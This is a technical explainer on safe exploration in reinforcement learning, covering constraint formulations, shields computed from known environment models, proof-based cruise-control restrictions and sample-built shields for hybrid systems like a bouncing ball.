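# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with a known environment model and with model-free methods

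## What does safe exploration mean, and what can a learner know in advance?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Over many steps, it learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. AlphaGo, which beat a human world champion at Go, relied on reinforcement learning, and engineers have tried the same methods on robots, cars and data centre cooling.

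An agent that starts out ignorant can learn what an action does only by trying it. This is called exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means using the best action found so far. A bad experiment in Go loses a game, but on a physical machine it can destroy the machine or hurt someone nearby, and this can happen long before the agent has learned anything useful. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the necessary experience without causing such damage.

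### The decision problem

Researchers usually write the agent's situation down as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect over an episode, one run from start to finish:

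$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the last step of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a delivery drone moving over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. Some cells contain buildings. If the drone chooses "north" in cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes it into cell 5B, where it hits a building. The cells are the states, the compass directions are the actions, and the transition function includes the effect of the wind.

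A simpler case has no wind. A cart is $d$ free cells from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$, a whole number from 0 to 3. At each step the cart brakes, holds or accelerates, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 within that range. It then advances by its new speed, and crashes if that is more than $d$ cells. The state is the pair $(d,v)$, and each action has exactly one outcome. For example, if a cart with five free cells and speed 2 accelerates, it will have two free cells and speed 3.

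### Harm before learning

Much of the standard theory assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state back to any other, given a suitable policy. A video game meets this assumption because the player can restart, but a robot at the bottom of a staircase may be unable to climb back up. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) object to the assumption in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*. They also measured how often an ordinary learner fails without protection. In one test, a robot on a slippery 20-by-20 grid had to cross a bridge with forbidden cells on both sides, and 15% of its moves took it to a random neighbouring cell or left it in place. The unprotected learner ended in a forbidden cell in 36.48% of 500 learning episodes. In a version of Pacman, the ghosts caught it in 52.69% of 20,000 episodes. Failure rates this high would be unacceptable when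 training a vehicle on a road.

Penalizing bad outcomes through the reward can make them rarer without eliminating them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on a simulated ball that an agent must keep bouncing by hitting it. Each hit carried a penalty of 1, and letting the ball stop bouncing carried a penalty of 1,000. The agent learned to use few hits, about 48 in two minutes, but its policy was still unsafe. In the paper's other test problems, larger penalties reduced the number of failures but did not reliably remove them.

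An agent that maximises average return will risk a penalty if the potential gain is large enough or failure is rare enough. Penalties have a worse problem during exploration, because an agent with no other information discovers the penalty by incurring it. The penalty can therefore hardly prevent the first crash, although it can prevent a second.

### Three safety requirements

We therefore need to specify safety separately from the reward. Let $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the set of forbidden states, and count each visit to one of them, or each use of a forbidden action, as one violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways researchers have formulated safety requirements. Three matter most for exploration.

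The strictest is that the agent never enters a forbidden state:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only over a stable surface. Even one early release is unsafe, however well the robot behaves at other times.

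Sometimes nobody can promise "never". A gust of wind or a failed sensor may defeat any policy, and then the designer can ask that the probability of any violation during the episode stay below a level $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H\right] \le \delta$$

This is a chance constraint, and the time limit $H$ is essential to it. If each step independently carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of violation, the chance of at least one violation is 63% over 1,000 steps and nearly 100% over 10,000. Without a time limit, almost no system with random failures could meet the requirement. $H$ is usually the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

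The third requirement puts a limit $\xi$ on a total cost, on average. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside the reward and demands

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the example is an electric car, whose energy use must not exceed what the battery holds before the car gets to a charging station. This is the most popular of the formulations, and the reason is largely convenience. The cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can add the two together with a weight, tune the weight, and otherwise proceed as before.

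The requirements are related, and the relation is easy to get wrong. Suppose the cost is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The total cost is then the number of violations, $N$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[N \ge 1] \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{P}_{\pi}[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N]$$

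An agent that keeps the expected number of violations below $\delta$ therefore also keeps the probability of any violation below $\delta$. The reverse does not hold. If the agent spends 50 steps in forbidden states in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, the probability of a violation is 0.01 but the expected number is 0.5. An expected-cost limit protects against violations only if it is small enough, since a limit of 1 allows a policy that commits exactly one violation in every episode.

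*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the inequality to define a cost constraint. For an episode with steps 0 to $T$, the cost is $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ in an unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ in a safe one, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the costs sum to $N-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of steps spent in unsafe states, so the constraint guarantees the probability limit. Discounting creates a gap between the constraint and the limit because later violations count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than a hundredth of what it would add at step 0. The gap is at most of the order of $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. A designer can close it by tightening the constant, but this makes the policy more cautious.

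An average limit is also a poor fit for a battery, because a car that meets it can still run out of charge on some trips. If the budget has to hold on every trip, the designer can add the remaining charge to the state and forbid it to fall below zero, which turns the budget into a "never" requirement. Wachi and colleagues prove the general version of this conversion, with discounting. Their proof draws partly on *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which treats cost budgets, forbidden states and step-by-step limits together and requires each to hold with probability one, even during training.

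### Safe while learning, or safe at the end

Each formula above constrains a single policy, but a learner goes through a long series of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n$, on the way to the one it keeps. Zhao and colleagues define safety after convergence as a condition on the final policy alone. Safety during training requires every $\pi_i$ to meet the condition.

Only the second is safe exploration. The first may be enough if all learning takes place in a simulator and the agent operates the real machine only afterwards. Learning from recorded data, without any interaction, is also harmless during training, although collecting the data may have been risky.

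Hasanbeig and colleagues complained in 2020 that most work called safe reinforcement learning protects the trained agent but does not ensure safety during training. The survey by Wachi and colleagues has a table of representative algorithms that shows whether each one's safety guarantee covers training, the converged policy, or both. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with the environment under the expected-cost requirement, only one has a guarantee for training. Among those that must respect a fixed limit at every step with probability one, seven of eight do.

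A promise of safety during learning is clear only if the safety requirement is specified. An agent can keep every intermediate policy within an expected-cost limit and still commit violations in every training episode. Under the "never" requirement, safety during learning means no violations at all.

### What the designer has beforehand

When an agent starts learning, it can rule out an action as harmful only if it has information linking that action to harm before anyone has tried it. Safe exploration methods differ mainly in what that information is. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists the assumptions behind each method it covers, which range from complete equations of motion to very little prior knowledge.

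The most complete knowledge a designer can have is the transition function itself, written as a set of equations or, for a finite problem, as a full table. The rules of the cart are an example. With equations, the designer can reason about every state at once, including states that no agent has visited or ever should visit.

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state. Zhao and colleagues call this black-box dynamics, or a digital twin. It gives the designer less information than equations do, because equations can always be turned into a simulator, but runs of a simulator yield only an estimate of the equations, and the designer may be unable to derive any general law from it. A simulator is much more useful if it can start in any state, because the designer can then test directly what happens to a cart moving at full speed two cells from the wall.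 If it can only run whole episodes from a fixed starting point, it will show that situation only if some policy reaches it.

A designer may also know the transition graph without its probabilities, meaning which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. For the drone in cell 4A, the graph shows only that "north" can end in 4B or 5B. This is enough information for the "never" requirement, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles as a two-player game against an environment that always picks the worst possible outcome. A probability limit above zero requires more information, because the graph doesn't distinguish a gust with a one-in-a-million chance from one with a 50% chance.

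Some designers have no description of the environment but do have a baseline policy, a way of behaving that they trust to be safe, though it may earn little reward. This could be an existing controller or a cautious hand-written routine. The learner starts from the baseline and departs from it only when its data indicate that doing so is safe. It often relies on a smoothness assumption, which limits how much the environment's response can change between neighbouring states.

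A set of safe states is another kind of prior knowledge, but a limited one, because it does not specify which actions keep the agent in those states.

Last comes the designer with nothing, whose agent sees states, rewards and costs as they arrive.

Real cases are often mixtures. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, write the next state as

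$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t)$$

where the engineer supplies $f$ and $g$ in advance, perhaps from a crude model that ignores friction, and the agent learns the unknown remainder $d(s_t)$ (not the cart's distance) from data. Knowledge of harm can also be missing when knowledge of motion is complete. A perfect physical model of a kitchen does not mark which collisions matter, and the table by Zhao and colleagues accordingly separates methods that know the cost function from methods that must learn it.

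### Two senses of "model-free"

In the textbook sense, an algorithm is model-free if it never estimates the transition function. Q-learning is the classic case. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the total reward to come, and after each step from $s$ to $s'$ it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \mu\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

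where $\mu$ is a step size. $P$ appears nowhere in this. The algorithm uses the one transition that it has just seen and moves on.

In the looser sense, "model-free" means only that the agent isn't given a model at the start. An agent that records its transitions, fits a model to them and plans with that model is model-free in this sense, but not in the strict sense, which excludes agents that learn a model.

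Safe reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between model-based and model-free methods, because many systems have one part that seeks reward and another that prevents harm, and the label may describe only the first. Hasanbeig and colleagues present their method as safe exploration for model-free reinforcement learning, and it does use Q-learning to seek reward. The protective part, however, starts with a belief about how the agent moves (in the grid test, that every move succeeds) and revises it by counting. It estimates the probability of reaching $s'$ as the number of times the action led there divided by the number of times the agent took that action. It then uses these estimates and a view of the cells within two steps to compute the risk of each action, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. With this protection, the failure rate fell from 36.48% to zero on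 the grid and from 52.69% to 10.77% in Pacman. The improvement comes from a model that the designers partly supplied and the agent partly learned.

### The contrast as drawn in 2023

Brorholt and colleagues briefly compare the two families of methods in their discussion of related work. Their own method builds a shield, a component that permits only actions that are safe according to a model of the environment. Given such a model, they write, they can construct the shield "just from simulations before the learning phase". They contrast this with several methods they call model-free, which they say make exploration safer but "without any guarantees". Some of these use barrier certificates, functions that are nonnegative on a set of safe states and satisfy a step-by-step condition that keeps the system inside that set. Others use Lyapunov functions, which in this field are functions of the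 state that satisfy a step-by-step condition that keeps the total expected cost under its limit. Brorholt and colleagues justify starting from a model by arguing that engineers can usually derive one from first principles and include probabilities for whatever they are unsure of.

Several of the works that Brorholt and colleagues cite for this division do not fit it. Cheng and colleagues, the first example for barrier certificates, require part of the model in advance and learn the rest, and they claim safety with high probability throughout learning. The work cited for Lyapunov functions is by Hasanbeig and colleagues, whose method instead protects the learner using the counted transition probabilities just described. A third work, by Berkenkamp and co-authors in 2017, has "model-based" in its title, and Brorholt and colleagues themselves credit it with a safe policy at high probability,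 which is a kind of guarantee. They also qualify the safety of their own method, claiming only strong statistical evidence for the shields they build from samples.

Specialists disagree about what some of these methods guarantee. Wachi and colleagues list the barrier method of Cheng and colleagues as safe during training, while Zhao and colleagues classify it under safety after convergence, provided that the learned part of the model estimates its uncertainty correctly.

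Cheng and colleagues state the sound argument behind the contrast better than the 2023 passage does. An agent without a model has to learn what is safe by interacting with the environment, so its early interactions may be unsafe. This argument concerns learners that are given neither a model nor a substitute for one, such as a baseline policy. Most of the methods on the 2023 list are given one or the other, so we cannot tell from their results whether the claim is true of learners that have neither.

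## How is a shield computed from a known model before learning starts?

If a designer knows every possible outcome of each action, the agent doesn't have to cause harm to learn which actions are harmful. Before the agent takes its first step, the designer can use the model to work out which actions could lead to a violation, now or later, and build a shield that blocks them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapting the shield from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs.

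### The safety game

The calculation treats the agent's situation as a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows, regardless of its probability. The agent wins if play never reaches a forbidden state.

To solve the game, the designer works backwards from the losses. Let $\text{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The lost set $L_0$ starts out as the set of forbidden states, and each round enlarges it:

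$$L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a,\ \text{Post}(s,a) \cap L_k \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

A state is lost if every action available in it can lead to a state already lost. The lost set can only grow and the number of states is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. The states outside the lost set form the winning region $W$. In each state of $W$, the shield permits exactly the actions for which $\text{Post}(s,a)$ lies entirely inside $W$. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the transition graph.

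In cell 4A, the delivery drone can go north or east, but either way the wind may push it into the building at 5B, so the first round of the computation marks 4A as unsafe.

The cart is easier to work through because each action has only one outcome, so there are no environment choices to check. $L_0$ contains only the crash. In round one, a state is lost if even braking causes a crash. Braking from speed $v$ gives speed $v-1$, so the cart crashes despite braking when $v-1$ is greater than $d$, which is true for $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$.

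Round two adds $(2,3)$. There, holding or accelerating crashes at once, and braking takes the cart two cells forward to $(0,2)$, which is already lost. The state $(3,3)$ survives, because the cart can brake to $(1,2)$, then to $(0,1)$, and then to a standstill at $(0,0)$. Round three adds nothing, and the winning region consists of the states with

$$d \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the braking distance, $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1$. The backward computation has found it without anyone supplying the formula.

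The shield looks up where each action leads:

| State | Brake | Hold | Accelerate | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(6,3)$ | $(4,2)$, safe | $(3,3)$, safe | $(3,3)$, safe | all three |
| $(5,3)$ | $(3,2)$, safe | $(2,3)$, lost | $(2,3)$, lost | brake |
| $(3,2)$ | $(2,1)$, safe | $(1,2)$, safe | $(0,3)$, lost | brake, hold |

At speed 3 the cart cannot go any faster, so accelerating has the same effect as holding. The middle row shows why the designer has to compute the whole winning region. A check of only the next step would allow the cart to hold its speed at $(5,3)$, because it doesn't crash on that step. But even if the cart brakes on the second step, it reaches $(0,2)$ and hits the wall on the third.

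### Why the guarantee covers the first step of learning

Suppose the agent starts in $W$. Every permitted action keeps it in $W$, whatever the environment does. The agent always has a permitted action, because the computation removed every state without one. By induction, the agent stays in $W$ forever, and $W$ contains no forbidden states.

The argument holds for any policy, whether the agent is fully trained or is untrained and picks permitted actions at random, so the shield satisfies the "never" requirement throughout learning. This requires that the agent starts inside $W$, that the model includes every outcome that can happen in the real environment, and that the shield has access to the agent's true current state.

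A shield built this way is also the most permissive one possible without more knowledge than the model contains. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action their shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which taking that action creates a real chance of a later violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

Assuming the worst case can still be very restrictive. Suppose the cart's brakes may fail at any step and leave its speed unchanged. In the game, the environment can make them fail every time, so every state where the cart is moving is a losing state, and the shield keeps the cart parked. When failures are rare, designers therefore often use shields that tolerate a small probability of violation.

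### What the model can leave out

The safety game leaves out the reward and any feature that affects neither the danger nor how it develops. For example, if the cart is on a track with up to 100 free cells, its distance from the wall and its speed make 404 states. Adding a destination, which could be any of 101 cells, raises the total to 40,804. The agent needs to know the destination to earn its reward, but the destination doesn't affect whether the cart can stop before the wall, so the designer can compute the shield on the 404 states.

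Some features change the motion. If a wet floor weakens the brakes, for example, the designer must either include wetness in the state or let the model allow both the wet and the dry outcome everywhere. The second option keeps the model smaller and is still safe, but the shield will block some actions that would be fine on a dry floor. Alshiekh and colleagues call such a simplified model an abstraction. It is valid as long as it allows every sequence of events that can occur in the real environment, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

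Some safety rules also depend on the past. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "at the next step", and a program turns them into an automaton that tracks how long ago the valve last moved. Combining this automaton with the model of the tank gives a game with 602 states.

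The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the valve's timing and flow rates, and did not have to be written into the rules. An opened valve stays open for three seconds and can add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so 94 litres could become 100. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve stays closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may drain away. The agent has to learn how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield does not need this information.

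### Blocking before or after the choice

There are two places to put the finished shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and the agent chooses from the list. This requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, usually as a mask over its actions. Masked versions exist of several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a safe action only if the choice was unsafe. It works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has already finished learning. (Brorholt and colleagues use the same two words differently, for shielding during learning and for shielding only afterwards.)

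With a post-shield, the agent can credit a reward to the wrong action. Say the cart is at $(5,3)$ and the agent chooses to hold. The shield brakes instead, the cart moves to $(3,2)$, and the agent receives a reward. The reward resulted from braking, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting it to the action that the shield executed. If the agent credited the reward only to holding, it would learn nothing about braking.

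Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for what to record for the rejected action. The agent can give it a penalty, and so learn that it is unsafe without causing a violation. Or the agent can give it the same reward as the executed action, and so learn to treat "hold" as equivalent to "brake" at $(5,3)$. The shield has to stay on after training in either case. With the penalty, nothing guarantees that the agent has learned to avoid every unsafe action. With the same reward, the final policy may choose "hold" at $(5,3)$, which would cause a crash without the shield. A pre-shield also has to stay on, because the agent never tries the blocked actions and its estimates of their value stay at their initial values.

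The choice of substitute also affects learning. In the basic construction, the post-shield always substitutes the same arbitrarily chosen safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In one of their tests, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid in order, without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. But the evidence on penalties is mixed, since an agent with three ranked actions and penalties did reach the maximum reward in a second, 9-by-9 grid. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) object that shields commonly pick a random safe action or a fixed fallback without considering the effect on the agent's later rewards. Their post-shield simulates safe continuations in the model and uses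 them to update the agent's value estimates locally. They report better performance in grid worlds, even when the simulations cover only a short way ahead.

### Does a shielded agent still converge?

Tabular Q-learning is proven to converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes a fixed MDP, which a shield that overrides actions might seem to violate.

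It doesn't, provided that the shield itself is fixed. Let $\sigma(b \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the shield executes $b$ when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. For a safe action, $\sigma(a \mid s,a) = 1$. From the agent's side, proposing $a$ leads to $s'$ with probability

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} \sigma(b \mid s,a)\, P(s' \mid s,b)$$

If $\sigma$ never changes, $P'$ doesn't change either, so the agent learns in an ordinary MDP. With a pre-shield, this MDP is the original one with the unsafe actions removed. Any algorithm that converges on MDPs therefore converges to the best policy that obeys the shield. If someone revises the shield during training, $P'$ changes and this argument no longer applies.

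If the shield has a memory, the agent must also observe the shield's internal state, or the process it sees will not be Markov. In the water tank, for example, whether the valve may be closed at a given water level can depend on how long it has been open. A rule like the cart's concerns only the current state, so the agent needs no extra information. The result also doesn't establish convergence for algorithms that had no convergence proof without a shield, which includes most of those that use neural networks.

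### What happened in the experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings: the two grid worlds, the water tank, a simulated car driving around a block, and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shields were quick to compute. It took 2 seconds for the smaller grid, where the robot also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, 0.6 seconds for the larger grid, and less than a second for the water tank.

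The car experiment shows that a shield may need little information. The agent used a neural network to learn from the car's position and heading in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank experiment, agents with and without a shield both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

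In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shielded agent never broke these rules, but it scored about the same as an agent without the shield. This suggests that shielding speeds up learning mainly when avoiding danger is a large part of the task.

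A demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* fits this explanation. One drone must deliver packages in a grid of buildings while a second drone flies in the same space. The model treats the second drone as an opponent that is trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however it actually moves. The learner received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step. A pre-shield masked its unsafe actions and so handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The shielded agent had no collisions in five runs. The unshielded agent eventually achieved a similar reward but took much longer, and the chart of its accumulated collisions over 120,000 steps has an axis that goes up to 1,500.

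The lack of violations in these tests is expected from the induction argument, since the models described the test environments correctly. The tests are therefore better evidence about learning speed than about safety. A restrictive shield can slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalize.

### Safe actions from a theorem prover

When distance and speed can take any real value, the states cannot all be listed, so Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) uses a mathematical proof instead. Its method, justified speculative control, starts from a model that combines differential equations for the motion with a set of control choices. An engineer uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof, to show that the system stays safe however often it repeats its control loop and whichever of the permitted choices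 it makes.

Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. Let $x$ be the gap between the cars and $u$ the rate at which it changes, negative when the cars are getting closer. The follower can widen the gap with relative acceleration $A$, or narrow it with relative acceleration $-B$. Each control period lasts at most $T$ seconds. Widening the gap is always permitted, and the controller may keep the current speed if $u = 0$. It may narrow the gap only if

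$$x + uT - \tfrac{1}{2}BT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(u-BT)^2}{2A}$$

The left side is the gap that would remain after a full period of narrowing, and the right side is the distance the follower would then need to stop closing in. This is the cart's braking rule for continuous motion. The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the control loop. The invariant serves the same purpose as the winning region and covers infinitely many states at once.

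The software then derives two checks from the proof. One tests whether a proposed action is permitted, and the agent may take only actions that pass. The other compares each observed step with the equations. As long as the observations match, the theorem guarantees that every state reached during learning is safe. If a step contradicts the equations, the restriction is no longer justified, and the agent may try any action.

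Fulton and Platzer trained agents with Q-learning and then tested each learned policy from 12,848 starting positions in which a crash was avoidable. After 100,000 training steps, the agent restricted by the proof never crashed in these tests, while the ordinary agent crashed from 10,492 positions (82%). The restricted agent still had most of the driving to learn, however. From 12,375 positions it braked so much that it lost the car in front, and it followed properly from only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary agent. Fulton and Platzer write that the restricted agent fell behind less often, but their table shows the opposite (12,375 positions against 2,284).

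The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues handle a wrong model in much the same way. If an observation contradicts the model, the safety game counts as won from then on, so the shield no longer blocks any action. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable in their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. A designer could instead have the machine stop or switch to a cautious fallback.

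### Building a shield today

For years, shielding required skills that few people in machine learning have. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say that the only tool they know of for building shields in probabilistic environments is their own program, Tempest. Users had to describe the environment in PRISM, a specialized modelling language, run Tempest from the command line, and connect its output to their learning code by hand. The new Python library TempestPy makes that connection for them. It comes with MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery floors and more moving characters to a popular collection of grid worlds and generates the PRISM model.

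Computing and applying a shield now takes three steps in an ordinary training script. First, a command generates the PRISM model from the grid world. Second, a component reads the model and the safety rule and computes, for every state and action, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking that action. Actions whose risk exceeds a user-set threshold count as unsafe. If the threshold is zero, the permitted actions are the same as in the safety game. Third, a wrapper around the environment passes the mask of permitted actions to the learning algorithm at every time step. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the wrapper offers the least risky ones.

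One of the test worlds contains an opponent that patrols a fixed route. The generated model omits this route and represents the opponent as always making the move that is worst for the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, and the number of times the agent was caught rose steadily throughout training.

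In MiniGridSafe, the model matches the environment because the software derives one from the other. Elsewhere, a person still has to write the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. An error in either can undermine the guarantee.

### Too many states, and harms nobody named

The computation is fast relative to the size of the graph, but graphs quickly become enormous. Ten safety-relevant features with ten values each already make ten billion states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more. TempestPy lists every state individually, which restricts it to small environments, as Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge. Complicated rules can also make shields much larger. Alechina and Logan point out that a shield's size can grow doubly exponentially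 with the length $n$ of the temporal-logic formula, like $2^{2^n}$.

A shield cannot prevent a harm that its specification leaves out, even with more computing power. The cart's shield uses only the distance $d$ to the wall, so if a person steps in between, $d$ stays the same and the shield lets the cart drive on. Adding people to the model solves this only if the cart's camera recognizes them. The shield can keep the agent out of states marked "collision", but it cannot check whether the vision system has classified an object correctly.

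A safety rule can require something useful to happen only if it sets a deadline. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. This is a safety rule because the drone has broken it if it hasn't arrived by then. A rule that the drone must arrive eventually is not a safety rule, because no matter how much time has passed, the drone might still arrive later. The cart's rule sets no deadline, so a cart that never leaves its starting position satisfies it.

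## What if the model can be simulated but not solved exactly?

The safety game requires a complete list of the states that each action can lead to. The cart's rules provide this list directly, and the cruise control equations were simple enough for an engineer to prove a braking rule. Many machines are harder to analyze because they are hybrid systems, in which smooth motion, described by differential equations, alternates with sudden jumps. For example, a voltage converter switches between two circuits, and a walking robot's foot hits the floor. An engineer can usually write a simulator for such a machine, but each run only shows what happens from one state, and the shield has to be right about infinitely many states.

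Brorholt and colleagues use a bouncing ball as their main example. Its state is a height $p$ and a velocity $v$. Gravity acts on the ball between bounces, and at each bounce its velocity reverses and shrinks to a random 85% to 97% of its previous size. Every 0.1 seconds the agent decides whether to hit the ball downwards, which only works if the ball is at least 4 metres up. States where $p \le 0.01$ and $|v| \le 1$ are forbidden, because a ball that low and slow will never rise high enough to be hit again.

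### Why exact answers are out of reach

Reachability is the question of whether a system can get from one given state to another. It is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Kamireddy (2018), in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis*, traces this to two-counter machines, simple programs that can carry out any computation by raising, lowering and testing two whole numbers. A hybrid system can simulate such a machine by storing the counters in its continuous variables, so an algorithm for reachability could determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. According to *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012), the problem is undecidable even for systems whose variables can only stand still or grow at a rate of 1.

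A shield solves an easier problem, since it only has to determine where the system can be after one control period. But a time limit helps only in some cases. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that the limit makes the problem decidable for a class of systems in which every variable's rate of change stays within fixed, nonnegative bounds. If variables can also decrease, the problem is undecidable again. Even in the decidable case, the worst instances take exponential time.

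The ball is one of the easier cases because its motion over 0.1 seconds follows polynomials. An algorithm can therefore decide whether one set of states leads to another, although this may take doubly exponential time. An answer is no longer guaranteed when the equations contain sines and cosines, as they do for a swinging pole.

One option is to overapproximate the reachable states by computing a set that is certain to contain all of them and may contain others. A shield built from such sets is safe, because the extra states can only make it more restrictive. The program JuliaReach computes such sets, and Brorholt and colleagues used it as the rigorous alternative to their own method.

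### Building the game from samples

Their method first divides the state space into cells of equal size. For the ball, a cell is a small range of heights combined with a small range of velocities. A cell is safe at the outset only if it contains no forbidden state. The game on these cells has a transition

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C'$$

whenever at least one state in cell $C$ can reach at least one state in cell $C'$ within one control period under action $a$.

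The designer can't check every state in a cell, so the program picks evenly spaced points. With four points per axis, a two-dimensional cell gets 16. From each point and for each action, the program simulates one control period and records the cell where the simulation ends. If the outcome is partly random, the designer can sample the random quantity as another axis, or use its worst value if that is known. For the ball, the worst bounce is the one that loses the most speed.

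The program then solves the game with the same backward computation used for the cart, but on cells instead of states. The finished shield finds the cell containing the current state and permits the actions whose recorded outcomes all lie in winning cells.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that this shield would be safe if the list of transitions were complete. It would also be more cautious than necessary, because the environment in the game can pick any state in the current cell, including states the machine isn't in. If the cells are too large, this can let the environment win from everywhere.

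Sampling causes the opposite error, because it can miss transitions. Suppose a system has one variable $x$ and cells of width 1, and some action moves $x$ to $3x-10$. Samples at the two ends of the cell between 4 and 5 land at 2 and just below 5, so the program records the cells $[2,3)$ and $[4,5)$. But every starting point between about 4.33 and 4.67 lands in $[3,4)$, which the program hasn't recorded. If $[3,4)$ is a lost cell, the shield will permit an action that it should block. A third sample in the middle would have found the missing cell, but in general no number of samples is certain to be enough.

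If the simulation misses a transition, the induction argument for the cart's safety no longer holds and the remaining guarantee is statistical, because one unrecorded outcome can take the agent out of the winning region.

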